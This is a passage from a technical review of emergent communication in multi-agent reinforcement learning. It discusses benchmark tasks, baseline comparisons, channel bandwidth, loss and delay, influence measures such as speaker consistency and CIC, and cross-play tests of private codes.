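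A score between the limits can mean that the agents ignore the channel or that they partly use it, depending on how the reward is counted. Papoudakis and colleagues mention an inferior solution, worth about −17, in which learners can get stuck. If the score counts one agent's reward, a listener that ignores the speaker and takes some time to reach the middle might score −17. If it counts the doubled reward, no pair can average −17 without communicating, so the stuck agents must have learned part of a code.

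IPPO's results weaken the 2017 case for a centralised critic. With 8 million steps, separately trained agents solved speaker–listener almost as well as agents with a centralised critic. They failed on the reference task, where the silent limit is −13.0 under the Farama rewards for one agent and −22.2 under OpenAI's. This is probably because the agents have to form two codes at once, one in each direction, and each agent's reward depends on both. A centralised critic still seems to help when credit is hard to assign, but it is not necessary for learning a simple code.

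The amount of training matters as much as the method. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) trained IPPO and four other methods on speaker–listener for 750,000 steps, with 25 seeds each. All five averaged between −25.6 and −25.9, and no run reached the target return of −10. Taken alone, this result would suggest that IPPO can't learn the task, although the 2025 result suggests that it learns the task easily. Lowe and colleagues trained their older methods for 25,000 episodes, or about 625,000 steps if each episode lasted 25 steps, which is also little training by current standards.

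### The same agents with and without a channel

A ranking of methods doesn't show how much of a score comes from messages, so researchers also train a baseline without them. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a baseline on several tasks, and it performed worst on all of them. In one task, two agents had to find two landmarks of the same colour and stand on them. EC-LangGround, whose agents can send messages, scored about the same as the baseline there, so its channel apparently added nothing to the return.

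In *RAVEN*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each agent four symbols that arrive one step late, much like the channels in the particle tasks. They argue that many methods choose the wrong thing to encode because they average over the receiver's situation. In the speaker–listener task, for example, when the target is red, the listener should push left if the red landmark is on the left and right if it is on the right. Averaged over all layouts, no colour favours a particular move, so a method that compares only these averages has no reason to give the colours different symbols. RAVEN compares the value of each move separately for different kinds of receiver situation, so the differences don't cancel.

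One version of RAVEN also avoids the problem of two agents learning at once. A teacher with access to all the agents' information first estimates what each move is worth to the receiver. The program then sorts the sender's situations into twelve types, tries all 611,501 ways of dividing them into four groups, and gives each group in the best division a symbol. It trains the sender on this code and then freezes the sender, so the receivers learn a code that no longer changes. Sun and colleagues compared this version with five recent communication methods on eight navigation settings, and it had the highest return in seven. Without the part that separates receiver situations, it lost 83% of its gain from communication.

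A second version needs no teacher and works inside QMIX, a method that learns a team's value by combining a value for each agent. In a predator–prey task, QMIX caught the prey in 53.2% of episodes without messages, and the same QMIX network with RAVEN's channel caught it in 96.0%. This is stronger evidence about the channel than a comparison between unrelated methods, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the symbols, because the version with messages also has extra network parts and an extra training signal.

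### Versions, tuning and seeds

The many versions of cooperative navigation put its published scores on very different scales, as five studies show.

| Study | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Iqbal and Sha | −2.09 | −1.74 |
| *MAGIC* (2026) | −25.2 | −18.8 |
| MACA study | −109.09 | −61.95 |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | −204.31 | −126.62 |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, with four agents | −1,963.23 | −766.84 |

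The last row comes from *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025). The ranges do not overlap because the studies used different team sizes, rewards or ways of averaging, so scores can only be compared within a row. Rankings also changed with team size in the Papadopoulos study, where QPLEX, a relative of QMIX, was the best of eleven methods with four agents and the worst with eight.

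Tuning can favour a method too. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every method separately, and for the particle tasks they tuned on speaker–listener. Their speaker–listener scores are thus close to the best each method could do, while their cooperative navigation scores come from settings tuned for another task. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used settings from the original papers or a software library's defaults, without extensive tuning. Both procedures are valid, but the second measures how well methods work with mostly ready-made settings. A paper that tunes its own method carefully but runs its rivals with default settings is harder to interpret. Dolan and colleagues reran one rival for 5 million steps, and it then had a 100% success rate.

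An average over seeds can also hide how many runs found a code. Suppose that a run on speaker–listener scores either −10.7 with a full code or −17 when stuck. If two runs in five got stuck, the average would be −13.2, close to the −13.10 that Papoudakis and colleagues report for IPPO. But five runs with the same mediocre code would also give that average. The reported uncertainty is ±3.50 for IPPO and ±0.30 for MAPPO, which suggests that IPPO's runs ended with very different scores. Wide variation also makes it harder to establish a difference between methods. IA2C, another separately trained method, scored −12.60 and was not significantly worse than MAPPO, while QMIX scored higher, at −11.56, but was significantly worse than MAPPO.

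Lowe and colleagues' 84% is a share of episodes, and they plotted the share of runs that learned the right policy separately. Either share can be higher, because a listener with a good code sometimes stops just short of the target, and one that goes to the middle sometimes happens to land on it.

The obvious remedy is to run more seeds, which faster training makes practical. *MATCHA* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that learn a model of their environment and plan by searching through possible futures. It keeps the simulation, planning and learning on the same graphics processor, which cut training time by a factor of up to 16.3 on tasks that include the particle environments.

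Even a reliable score does not show which code the agents use or how strongly one agent affects another. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) therefore measured the speaker's influence on the listener separately from the return. In their first paper on riddles, Foerster and colleagues trained agents to play prisoners who stand in a line and must each name the colour of their own hat, red or blue. Each prisoner sees the hats in front and hears the answers from behind. In the best plan, the first to answer reports whether the number of blue hats ahead is even or odd, and the others can then work out their own colours. With three or five prisoners, the first answer matched this plan in every trial. With twelve or more, it matched only about half the time, no better than chance, but the team still scored close to the maximum. Foerster and colleagues believe the larger teams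 had spread the information over many prisoners' answers.

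## Experiments that change the channel's size, cost and reliability

Comparisons between learning methods change many things at once. Changing only the channel, while keeping the task and learning method fixed, tests more directly whether a team relies on its messages. If it does, its return should fall when researchers shrink the channel, penalize each message, drop some messages or let agents send them less often. If the return doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret.

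### Flat curves, floors and ceilings

A team may earn the same return with 4, 16 and 64 symbols for any of three reasons, which a plot of return against bandwidth can't distinguish. The messages may be useless, as they would be in cooperative navigation. Four symbols may be enough, as in the speaker–listener task, which needs only three. Or the agents may have failed to learn a code with any of these vocabulary sizes.

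*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shorter messages in simulated StarCraft battles, where each unit is an agent with limited sight. Shortening the messages barely changed performance on one map, but strong compression slowed learning on a harder one. The paper attributes the first result to compact protocols designed by a language model, though the result would be the same if the units could win without messages.

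Comparing a team with two reference teams can usually show how much its messages help. The floor is a team with the same observations but no messages. The ceiling is a team whose agents receive their teammates' observations directly, so they don't need messages. If the floor team scores $F$, the ceiling team $C$ and the team under test $R$, the messages close a share $(R-F)/(C-F)$ of the gap.

| Floor and ceiling | Position of the flat curve | Likely meaning |
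|---|---|---|
| Close together | Near both | Messages have little to add |
| Far apart | Near the ceiling | The smallest channel tested is enough |
| Far apart | Near the floor | The agents haven't learned to use the channel |
| Far apart | In between | Messages help, and something other than channel size is the limit |

In a simple task, researchers can calculate the average score of a silent team and the best possible score. In the matrix game of *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning* (2023), each of $N$ agents receives a number, broadcasts one message and then guesses whether all the numbers were the same. The numbers match half the time, so a silent team averages $N/2$ correct guesses and a perfect team gets all $N$. In larger tasks, researchers estimate both scores by training teams, which may fall short of the best possible play.

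### Counting the data each agent receives

In *HiComm*, Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained both reference teams on three benchmarks: a simulated attack on a company's computer network, StarCraft battles with five units a side, and a football counter-attack. An agent that needs information picks a topic, such as one part of the network, and a teammate to ask. The teammate chooses one item it can observe on that topic and sends back the item's features unchanged. The agents learn what to ask for and whom to ask, but they don't invent a code, because the numbers in the reply already have a meaning.

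Zhao and colleagues measure cost as the size of the messages one agent receives per step, multiplied by the length of the episode. In the network task, a reply holds five numbers and an episode lasts 500 steps. At four bytes per number, the replies total about 10 KB, slightly more than the 7.7 KB they report, so their figure probably leaves out the queries. The table shows their results on this task with agents trained by MAPPO. CACOM agents broadcast short summaries and then send tailored messages, while T2MAC agents send messages only to selected teammates.

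| Team | Reward | Share of the gap closed | KB per receiver per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages (floor) | 990 | 0% | 0 |
| T2MAC | 1,554 | 50% | 134.2 |
| CACOM | 1,692 | 63% | 36.8 |
| HiComm | 1,941 | 85% | 7.7 |
| All teammates' observations (ceiling) | 2,110 | 100% | 8,420.6 |

T2MAC's agents received almost four times as much data as CACOM's and earned less, so the amount of data is a poor guide to its usefulness. The 85% also depends on which silent team's score is used as the floor. Silent agents trained with IPPO earned 1,436 on the same task, so the MAPPO floor of 990 is well below what a silent team can do. Measured from 1,436, HiComm closes 75% of the gap and T2MAC 18%. Among the teams trained with IPPO, T2MAC closed 57% of the gap and HiComm 28%.

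The result also depends on the measure. Zhao and colleagues counted how often the attackers completed the last stage of an attack, too. With IPPO, the silent team did so 246 times in 100 episodes, HiComm 262 times and the ceiling team 720 times, so HiComm closed about 3% of the gap between the silent and ceiling teams.

A floor, here a team without messages, can also show that messages hurt performance. In StarCraft battles with units of the Protoss race, agents trained with QMIX won 69% of the time without messages, 53% with CACOM and 50% with T2MAC. HiComm's agents won 78%, and the ceiling team 81%. Without the floor, a reader would see that HiComm beat CACOM and T2MAC, but not that those two did worse than the team that sent no messages.

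### More or fewer symbols

*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared teams using different vocabulary sizes with a floor and a ceiling. In its main task, four predators hunt on a small grid, and at least two must corner a prey to catch it. Neither the floor team nor the ceiling team could exchange messages, but the ceiling team's predators could see each other. Every team with messages scored between the two, and the return rose as the vocabulary grew. Teams sending 32-bit strings, which allow about four billion different messages, matched teams sending real numbers.

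In their second task, the trained silent team's score can be a misleading floor. Five agents, drawn at random from 20 participants, each pull one of five levers, and the score is the share of levers that at least one agent pulls. Random pulling earns $1-(4/5)^5 = 0.67$ on average, and the trained silent team did about as well. But a silent team could do better by assigning four participants to each lever in advance. A lever then goes unpulled only if none of its four participants is drawn, which has probability 0.28, so the team would average 0.72. A score of 0.70 would therefore beat the trained silent team without proving that the agents used messages.

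In the lever task, teams that sent one symbol per message generally improved as the vocabulary grew to 128 symbols, and did worse beyond that. Twenty symbols should have been enough, because each participant could have its own and the five agents could then divide the levers by rank. Extra symbols seem to make a code easier to find, until there are too many to learn. Scores that rise with vocabulary size can therefore reflect how easily agents learn a code as well as how much information the task requires.

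The maze experiments in *Over-communicate no more* support the same conclusion. In one, the speaker could send a message only at the start of the episode. One symbol would have been enough to identify the goal's corner, but the best pairs conveyed only part of the route and took at least 12 steps instead of nine. When the speaker could send three symbols in a row, which allows 125 messages, the best pair had a separate message for each corner.

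Teams with messages can also beat a baseline meant as a ceiling. Li and colleagues had three walking robots carry a load together, and gave one team full sensors but no messages. Teams with fewer sensors and a channel did better, because the full sensors covered only neighbouring robots, while messages also carried information from robots further away. However, the team with a 256-symbol channel scored lower than the team with neither messages nor full sensors.

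Changing the vocabulary usually also changes the size of the agents' networks, which can affect learning. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* avoids this by compressing each message in transit and rebuilding it on arrival, so the networks stay the same at every level of compression. In *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026), the channel instead transmits only the first $k$ numbers of each message.

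Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to choose which information to keep when compressing messages. On StarCraft maps, cutting message length from 30% to 5% of the length of the agent's observation lowered the win rates of two existing methods. Win rates fell more for the method in which each agent has fewer partners, probably because each message matters more there.

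Their own method adds random noise to each message during training and penalises a sender whose messages differ from a fixed noise distribution. Informative messages incur a larger penalty when that distribution is narrower. For a number with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, the penalty is about 100 times larger if the fixed noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. A sender therefore does best to transmit only information that raises the return by more than the penalty.

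At 5%, their agents won 91.6% of battles on one map and 84.1% on a second, while an existing method with messages six times as long won 86.8% and 78.8%. QMIX without such messages did worse than their method on every task, so the short messages probably helped. But the messages were still strings of real numbers, and after training the agents sent them without the noise, so message length doesn't show how many bits the agents used.

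More message content can also hurt a trained team. In *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective*, Sun, He and colleagues (2025) set random parts of the combined incoming messages to zero, and some teams then did better than they had with the full messages.

RAVEN, whose agents choose among four symbols, provides the clearest evidence that a few bits can be enough. Sun and colleagues report that, averaged over StarCraft and particle tasks, it beat methods with messages of 2,000 to 4,000 bits. It also beat silent agents by a large margin in predator–prey, which suggests that the small channel was useful.

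### A price on each message

Bandwidth limits what agents can send, and a penalty on communication shows which messages they still choose to send. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) defines the communication cost of a step as the total number of bits in the messages sent. A silent agent adds nothing, so agents can reduce the cost by sending shorter or fewer messages. In *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025), agents learn how precise to make each message, so training determines the bandwidth they use.

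*Over-communicate no more* compared several penalties for sending messages in a maze with two junctions, where the shortest route to the goal takes nine moves and reaching it gives each agent a reward of 1. A listener that can't see or remember needs a symbol for every move, nine in total. A listener that sees the three squares in front of it can follow the corridors alone and needs a symbol only at each junction. When there was no penalty, speakers sent a message at every step in both conditions, so the number of messages sent didn't show how many the listener needed.

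A fixed penalty of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 points per message made speakers send fewer messages, but few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably. At 0.05, a pair with a working code loses only 0.45 points for sending nine messages, less than the 1 point it earns for success. But an untrained pair that sends a message at every step of a failed 100-step episode loses 5 points. Silence is therefore safer until the agents have found a code, but they can't find one without sending messages. Starting with no penalty and raising it later solved this problem, but the pairs then kept sending almost as many messages as before.

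The version that worked best gave the listener a symbol only if it spent a step standing still to ask for one. Trained listeners asked 2.06 times per episode with partial sight and 9.76 times without, close to the minimums of two and nine. Each step spent asking reduced the discounted reward by only about 1%, and a listener that doesn't know the way loses little by stopping to ask.

The meaning of the symbols also depended on what the listener could see. Each symbol stood for one move when the listener was blind, but with partial sight the same symbol could mean "go up" in a corridor and "turn right" at a junction. When the agents also had memory and messages were free, some speakers repeated one symbol for the first four steps to announce the coming turn. Listeners that had to ask still did so mostly at the junctions, even when they had memory and could have asked earlier. In two other mazes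 the view was more ambiguous, so the listener had to rely more on the speaker.

If the listener has a memory, reaching the goal is weak evidence that it used the messages. Going to a corner and back takes 18 moves, so a listener that remembers where it has been could visit all four corners in 63 moves and reach the goal within the 100-step limit without any message. The number of steps is better evidence, because a listener searching without messages rarely takes the shortest route.

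### Lost and late messages

Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, tested message loss in a speaker–listener task with five landmarks instead of three. Their main concern was experience replay, where a stored step may contain a symbol from a code the speaker has since changed. Their correction replaces the symbol in the listener's stored observation with the one the speaker would send now.

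Without the correction, the methods of Lowe and colleagues and of Iqbal and Sha earned about as much as a listener that reliably reached four of the five landmarks, possibly because two landmarks shared a symbol. Such an imperfect code is hard to replace with a better one. With the correction, pairs reached all five landmarks more often, and individual runs often jumped from the lower reward to the higher one.

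In another version, a random 25% of messages were lost, and the listener received zeros instead. Ahilan and Dayan found that the correction still helped if the rewritten data lost messages at the same rate. If the rewritten data lost no messages, the results were about as good as with no correction. Pairs trained with message loss learned an effective code and coped much better with lost messages in later tests than pairs trained without it.

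This tolerance doesn't mean the listener could do without messages. The speaker can repeat the same symbol at every step, so at 25% loss about 19 of 25 copies arrive, and the first to arrive takes 1.3 attempts on average. The listener can also observe its own velocity and keep its direction when a message is missing. A rover that needs a new instruction at each step tolerates less loss, because a lost instruction isn't always repeated.

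At higher rates of loss, repetition no longer makes up for the missing messages. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) considers loss rates from 60% to above 90%, where a repeated symbol may take ten attempts to get through, or 40% of a 25-step episode. In its setting, each message arrives whole or not at all, because digital networks discard a packet that fails its error check. This model of loss suits small vocabularies, since a symbol easily fits into one packet.

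*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes earlier remedies for unreliable channels. Kim and colleagues dropped messages at random during training, much as Ahilan and Dayan did. Zhang and colleagues had agents keep a buffer of earlier messages. In a method called DACOM, agents learn how long to wait for late messages.

Message delay lowers a speaker–listener pair's reward most at the start of the episode. The average squared distance between a random starting point and a random landmark is 4/3, so under the Farama rewards a listener that waits in place for its first symbol loses 1.33 points per step on average. With a delay of five steps instead of one, it would lose about 5.3 more points. Later delays matter little because the target stays the same.

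Delays affect the score in cooperative navigation only if messages are useful, so *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) uses versions of cooperative navigation and predator–prey in which agents can't see their teammates. Each message arrives after a random delay of one to five steps. There are four levels of difficulty and a condition without delay for comparison.

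### Speaking less often

Agents may also have few chances to communicate. Dolan and colleagues designed AsynCoMARL for settings such as satellites, which can't always exchange messages on a common schedule. In their simulations, each agent acts only every few steps, at an interval that the environment draws at random for each episode. Two agents exchange information only if they are close together and act at the same step. Communication is therefore asynchronous, and it is sparse because agents rarely act at the same step.

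The tests used rover–tower and a version of cooperative navigation in which satellites with realistic orbital motion each fly to an assigned goal. Communication frequency is the number of messages sent divided by the number that would be sent if every agent messaged every other at every step. An episode counts as a success only if all the agents reach their goals. Each pair of figures gives the communication frequency and the success rate.

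| Method | 3 satellites | 10 satellites | Rover–tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsynCoMARL | 0.10, 97% | 0.05, 86% | 0.14, 50% |
| MAAC | 0.21, 100% | 0.08, 100% | 0.21, 56% |
| asyncMAPPO | 0.21, 100% | 0.15, 100% | 0.24, 0% |
| TransfQMix | 0.13, 42% | 0.18, 19% | 0.40, 0% |
| GCS | 1.00, 100% | 1.00, 1% | – |
| CACOM | 0.26, 0% | 0.10, 0% | – |
| DGN | 0.20, 0% | 0.06, 0% | – |

Dolan and colleagues report that AsynCoMARL sent 26% fewer messages with similar success and collision rates. Its message frequency was 27% to 52% lower than MAAC's across four team sizes, but the MAAC figures are hard to compare because MAAC has no message channel of its own. AsynCoMARL also succeeded less often than MAAC at every team size. With ten satellites, it had 6.4 collisions per satellite per episode, against 4.2 for MAAC and 25.7 for asyncMAPPO.

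The satellite results don't show whether the satellites need a few messages or none. Each satellite has its own goal, which it could probably reach alone, so messages might mainly help it avoid collisions. The closest comparison to a team without communication is a simplified version that lacks the network for processing messages. The full method improved the success rate by 64% to 83% over this version, but agents in the simplified version still communicated when they were active at the same step.

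Rover–tower gives better evidence, because a rover can't see its destination. Four rovers would almost never all arrive by chance, so a 50% success rate means that they got information from the towers, through whatever channel. AsynCoMARL did this with a third fewer messages than MAAC, and its agents took 55% of the episode on average, compared with 84% for MAAC's. The two methods that never succeeded communicated more often than either, so sending more messages didn't make up for the lack of a working code.

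## Experiments that alter messages or partners after training

After training, researchers can change the symbol an agent receives to test whether it acts on that symbol, or replace its partner with an agent from outside the team to test whether the newcomer can interpret the team's code. Both tests use a team that is already trained, while changing a channel's size or the penalty for using it usually requires training new teams.

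### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if at least one message would change its behaviour compared with an all-zero message. Each can occur without the other. A speaker may name the target correctly while the listener ignores the message, and a listener may react to symbols that the speaker picks at random. Almost any trained network meets both definitions to some small degree, so researchers measure the amount of signalling or listening.

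A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$\mathrm{SC} = \sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\ln\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

The mutual information between a sender's message and its action is zero if the message contains no information about the action. With two actions, it can be at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The speaker in speaker–listener and the towers in rover–tower never move, so researchers would have to use the sender's observation, such as the target's colour, instead of its action.

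Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula, but $a$ is the receiver's next action. It is meant to measure listening, but it can miss a perfect listener. Suppose that a listener always goes to the landmark the speaker names, and that red and blue are equally likely to be on either side:

| Symbol | Layout | Listener's move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (red) | Red on the left | Left |
| 1 (red) | Red on the right | Right |
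| 2 (blue) | Red on the left | Right |
| 2 (blue) | Red on the right | Left |

Each combination of symbol and move occurs in a quarter of episodes, as it would if the two were unrelated, so instantaneous coordination is zero.

The causal influence of communication, or CIC, avoids this by changing the symbol while everything else the receiver observes stays the same. For each of $T$ test situations, with receiver's observation $o_i$, a researcher computes the receiver's action probabilities after every possible symbol and then averages:

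$$\mathrm{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{m} p(m) \sum_a \pi(a \mid o_i, m)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid o_i, m)}{p_i(a)}, \qquad p_i(a) = \sum_m p(m)\,\pi(a \mid o_i, m).$$

In the example, with red on the left, symbol 1 always leads to "left" and symbol 2 always to "right". If both symbols have weight 1/2, the CIC is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the highest possible value for two moves. If the listener made the matching move only 75% of the time, the CIC would be 0.13.

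Lowe and colleagues' published algorithm sets the weights $p(m)$ to the sender's probability of sending each symbol in that situation. A speaker with a perfect code almost certainly sends one particular symbol, so these weights would make the CIC near zero however closely the listener followed the messages. Equal weights avoid this problem.

The formula also measures only the message's effect on the receiver's next action. That suits a rover, which needs a new instruction at every step. But a listener with memory may act on the first symbol and ignore the rest, so a test late in the episode would show no influence even though the listener had depended on the message. Lowe and colleagues suggest measuring the effect on behaviour over a longer period, using a sample of messages to limit computation.

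### Messages that predict actions but don't affect them

The 2019 study trained pairs of agents on matrix games, in which each agent picks an action and a table gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions. The two agents' rewards differed, so their interests only partly overlapped. Agents had four, six or ten symbols in games with two, four or eight actions per agent, respectively. In each round, one agent sent a symbol, the other replied with a symbol, and then both acted at the same time. Sending a symbol did not directly affect rewards. The agents learned with REINFORCE for 250,000 episodes.

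When Lowe and colleagues kept the payoffs the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. They settled on a single action, or cycled through actions if their interests were opposed. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, so that each agent would be less sure what the other would do. The messages now seemed informative. Over 1,000 test games with two actions, speaker consistency was 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Plots of the policies also showed one agent clearly signalling its next action.

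To check whether the messages were useful, the researchers trained other pairs in which each agent received a random symbol, whatever its partner sent. The table also includes pairs whose agents used separate networks for acting and for sending messages, and pairs in which training never adjusted the part of the network that chose the message.

| Training condition | 2×2: SC | 2×2: reward | 4×4: SC | 4×4: reward | 8×8: SC | 8×8: reward |
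|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 1.43 | 0.510 | 1.63 | 0.541 | 1.12 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 1.42 | 0.487 | 1.60 | 0.597 | 1.13 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 1.41 | 0.124 | 1.58 | 0.020 | 1.12 |
| Untrained message output | 0.171 | 1.39 | 0.428 | 1.65 | 0.686 | 1.07 |

Speaker consistency was as high with scrambled messages as without them, and the rewards barely differed. Since scrambled messages can't help the agents, the correlation between messages and actions did not arise because it was useful.

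The correlation between messages and actions arose from the network's architecture. Each agent had one network, with shared layers feeding separate outputs for the action and the message. To choose well, the shared layers had to sort games by which action was best. The message output read from the same layers, so its symbols tended to follow the same sorting, even if training never adjusted that output. With separate networks, the correlation nearly disappeared in the 2×2 and 8×8 games and fell by about three quarters in the 4×4 games. The pattern was the same when agents remembered the previous five rounds. In that version, speaker consistency in 2×2 games was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambling and 0.016 with separate networks.

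The CIC also indicated that messages had almost no effect on the receiver. It was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of 2×2 games, 97.9% of 4×4 games and 99.9% of 8×8 games. The minimum of the published values is the logarithm of the number of symbols (1.386 for four symbols), not zero, so the relevant figure is the excess over that minimum. The excess averaged 0.022 in 2×2 games and 0.005 or less in the larger ones. Because the 2% margin is a percentage of the minimum, it can include receivers that messages do influence. If the excess measures influence as the formula does, a receiver in a 2×2 game that took an action 61% of the time after the symbol suggesting it, and 39% of the time after a different symbol, would still count as unaffected. The unchanged rewards under scrambling are therefore the stronger evidence.

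The agents probably ignored the messages because they were redundant. Both agents saw both payoff tables, and when the researchers trained a separate network to predict an agent's action, leaving out that agent's message hardly reduced the network's accuracy. The result may therefore not apply to tasks such as speaker–listener and rover–tower, where the receiver has no other source for what the messages contain. The study does show that correlation between a sender's symbols and its behaviour isn't evidence that other agents use the messages.

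*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports the opposite result in a game where only the sender knows the target. Over six runs of 100,000 decisions each, the receiver chose correctly 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50.0% with none. Replacing the symbol while holding the state fixed changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average, so the receiver did almost exactly what the symbol indicated. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models, auditing systems whose agents pass each other internal vectors instead of text.

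### Why deleting messages is a weak test

The obvious experiment on a trained team is to delete its messages, usually by setting them to zero, and see whether the score falls. Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on this test because neural networks can behave badly on inputs unlike those in their training. If an agent's message inputs have always contained exactly one 1, a row of zeros is unfamiliar, and the agent may fail even if the messages never gave it any useful information.

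In the particle tasks, a listener receives zeros during training, but only at the first step of an episode, so it may have learned that zeros mean "wait". If so, replacing every message with zeros would make it stand still and do worse than a listener trained without messages.

A no-message baseline avoids both problems because its agents learn from scratch without a channel, but they are a different team. To test a particular team, researchers can replace each symbol with another that the sender uses, for instance by shuffling messages between episodes. The receiver then gets a familiar input with the wrong content. Shuffling can still produce combinations that never occurred in training, such as a tower telling its rover to keep going right when the rover has just overshot. Rover–tower is well suited to the test because a rover that observes only its latest symbol can't detect such a mismatch.

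A shortcut is to look at the weights that connect the message inputs to the rest of the receiver's network. If they are all zero, the receiver can't be using the messages, but nonzero weights don't show that it is. In the matrix games these weights were about as large as those for the payoffs, although the agents made almost no use of the messages.

A single episode can suggest, without proving, that a message changed an agent's behaviour. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three agents, one of them blind, hunt prey on a 10 × 10 grid. In the sample episode, agent 1 finds the prey at step 9 and broadcasts a message, and the blind agent 2 turns round at step 10 and heads for the prey. The study also reports that the team earns more reward with communication on. To attribute agent 2's turn to the message, a researcher would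 have to replay step 10 with a different message and see whether agent 2 still turned.

### Private codes and cross-play

A team can depend completely on its messages and still use a code that no one else understands. Researchers test for this with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the score for two trained pairs, $A$ and $B$, as the average return of the two mixed teams:

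$$\mathrm{XP}(A, B) = \frac{J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2)}{2}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, and $A_1$ is the first agent of pair $A$. Self-play is the score agents get with the partners they trained with. A large gap between self-play and cross-play suggests that agents rely on habits specific to their own training run.

In the speaker–listener task, the size of this gap follows from the number of codes. If two pairs each learned one of the six perfect codes at random, a speaker from one pair and a listener from the other would have the same code one time in six. They would agree on exactly one landmark half the time and on none a third of the time. The listener would therefore go to the right landmark in a third of episodes, the same rate as guessing.

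A listener that confidently follows a stranger's code would earn a lower return than a silent listener. In the three-landmark example worked out earlier, it goes to a random landmark and loses 8/9 per step on average, while a silent listener waits at the centre and loses 4/9.

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, measured something similar in a physical simulation resembling a single rover–tower pair. An aerial observer sees which of four sectors contains the goal and sends a ground vehicle one of four symbols per decision. Over 25 seeds, the vehicle reached the goal in 98.3% of episodes with learned messages and in none when trained without messages. A hand-written silent strategy succeeded in 24.2% of episodes, so the agents trained without messages had not found the best silent strategy, but learned messages still outperformed the hand-written one by 74 percentage points.

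When Chauhan and Bera paired observers and vehicles from different runs, success fell from 98.0% to 14.4% over all 600 ordered pairs of seeds. This is below the silent strategy's 24.2%, so a foreign code was worse than no code. Even the best translation they could construct by relabelling the symbols left at least 77% of the gap. One likely reason is that a useful symbol tells the vehicle what to do next, which depends on its location as well as the goal, so the symbol's meaning changes with the situation and a fixed relabelling cannot translate it.

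*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports both tests on one set of agents. The receiver's probability of the correct answer rose from 0.334 under silence to 0.803 when it received a symbol from its trained partner. Swapping partners showed that each pair had its own code, although some codes matched by chance.

The two tests answer different questions, and either can come out either way:

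| | Receiver's behaviour changes with the symbol | Receiver's behaviour doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| **Strangers score as well as partners** | The code has a shared meaning | Messages don't matter, and the agents coordinate by sight or by widely shared habits |
| **Strangers score worse** | The code is probably private | The agents have private habits that don't involve messages |

Good cross-play alone isn't evidence of communication. In cooperative navigation, agents that each cover the nearest free landmark might work well with partners they didn't train with, even without a communication channel.

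Partners can coordinate perfectly even if they interpret a symbol differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents took turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a state and sent a signal, the receiver chose an action, and both learned only whether they had succeeded. All the groups learned to succeed every time. In some groups, however, the sender would have chosen a different action if it had received its own signal. One agent may use a signal for state 1 while its partner uses the same signal for state 2. They still succeed, because each learns what the signal means when the other sends it. These groups could not coordinate when a new agent joined. The problem did not arise when at least three agents learned together and every agent could interact with every other. The reference task, in which both agents speak and listen, also allows a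 separate code in each direction.

Most cross-play experiments pair agents from training runs that differ only in their random seed, whereas agents meeting for the first time in practice would also come from different programmers. To test how much this matters, Wolski and colleagues trained 22 versions of one method on Yokai, a cooperative card game, varying details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule. They kept the 11 versions that played well enough with their own partners. Average cross-play scores were 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions, so different seeds were a reasonable substitute for separate implementations, at least for this method and game.

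### Failures that aren't about codes

Agents can score lower in cross-play than in self-play even when their codes don't clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. Alice presses any of $N$ buttons, and one of $2N$ bulbs lights up. Whether the bulb's number is odd or even always gives the right answer, whichever button she pressed, so they have no code to agree on. Agents trained together still failed with strangers, because Bob had only learned about the bulbs his own partner used. After training with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, Bob succeeded with every partner.

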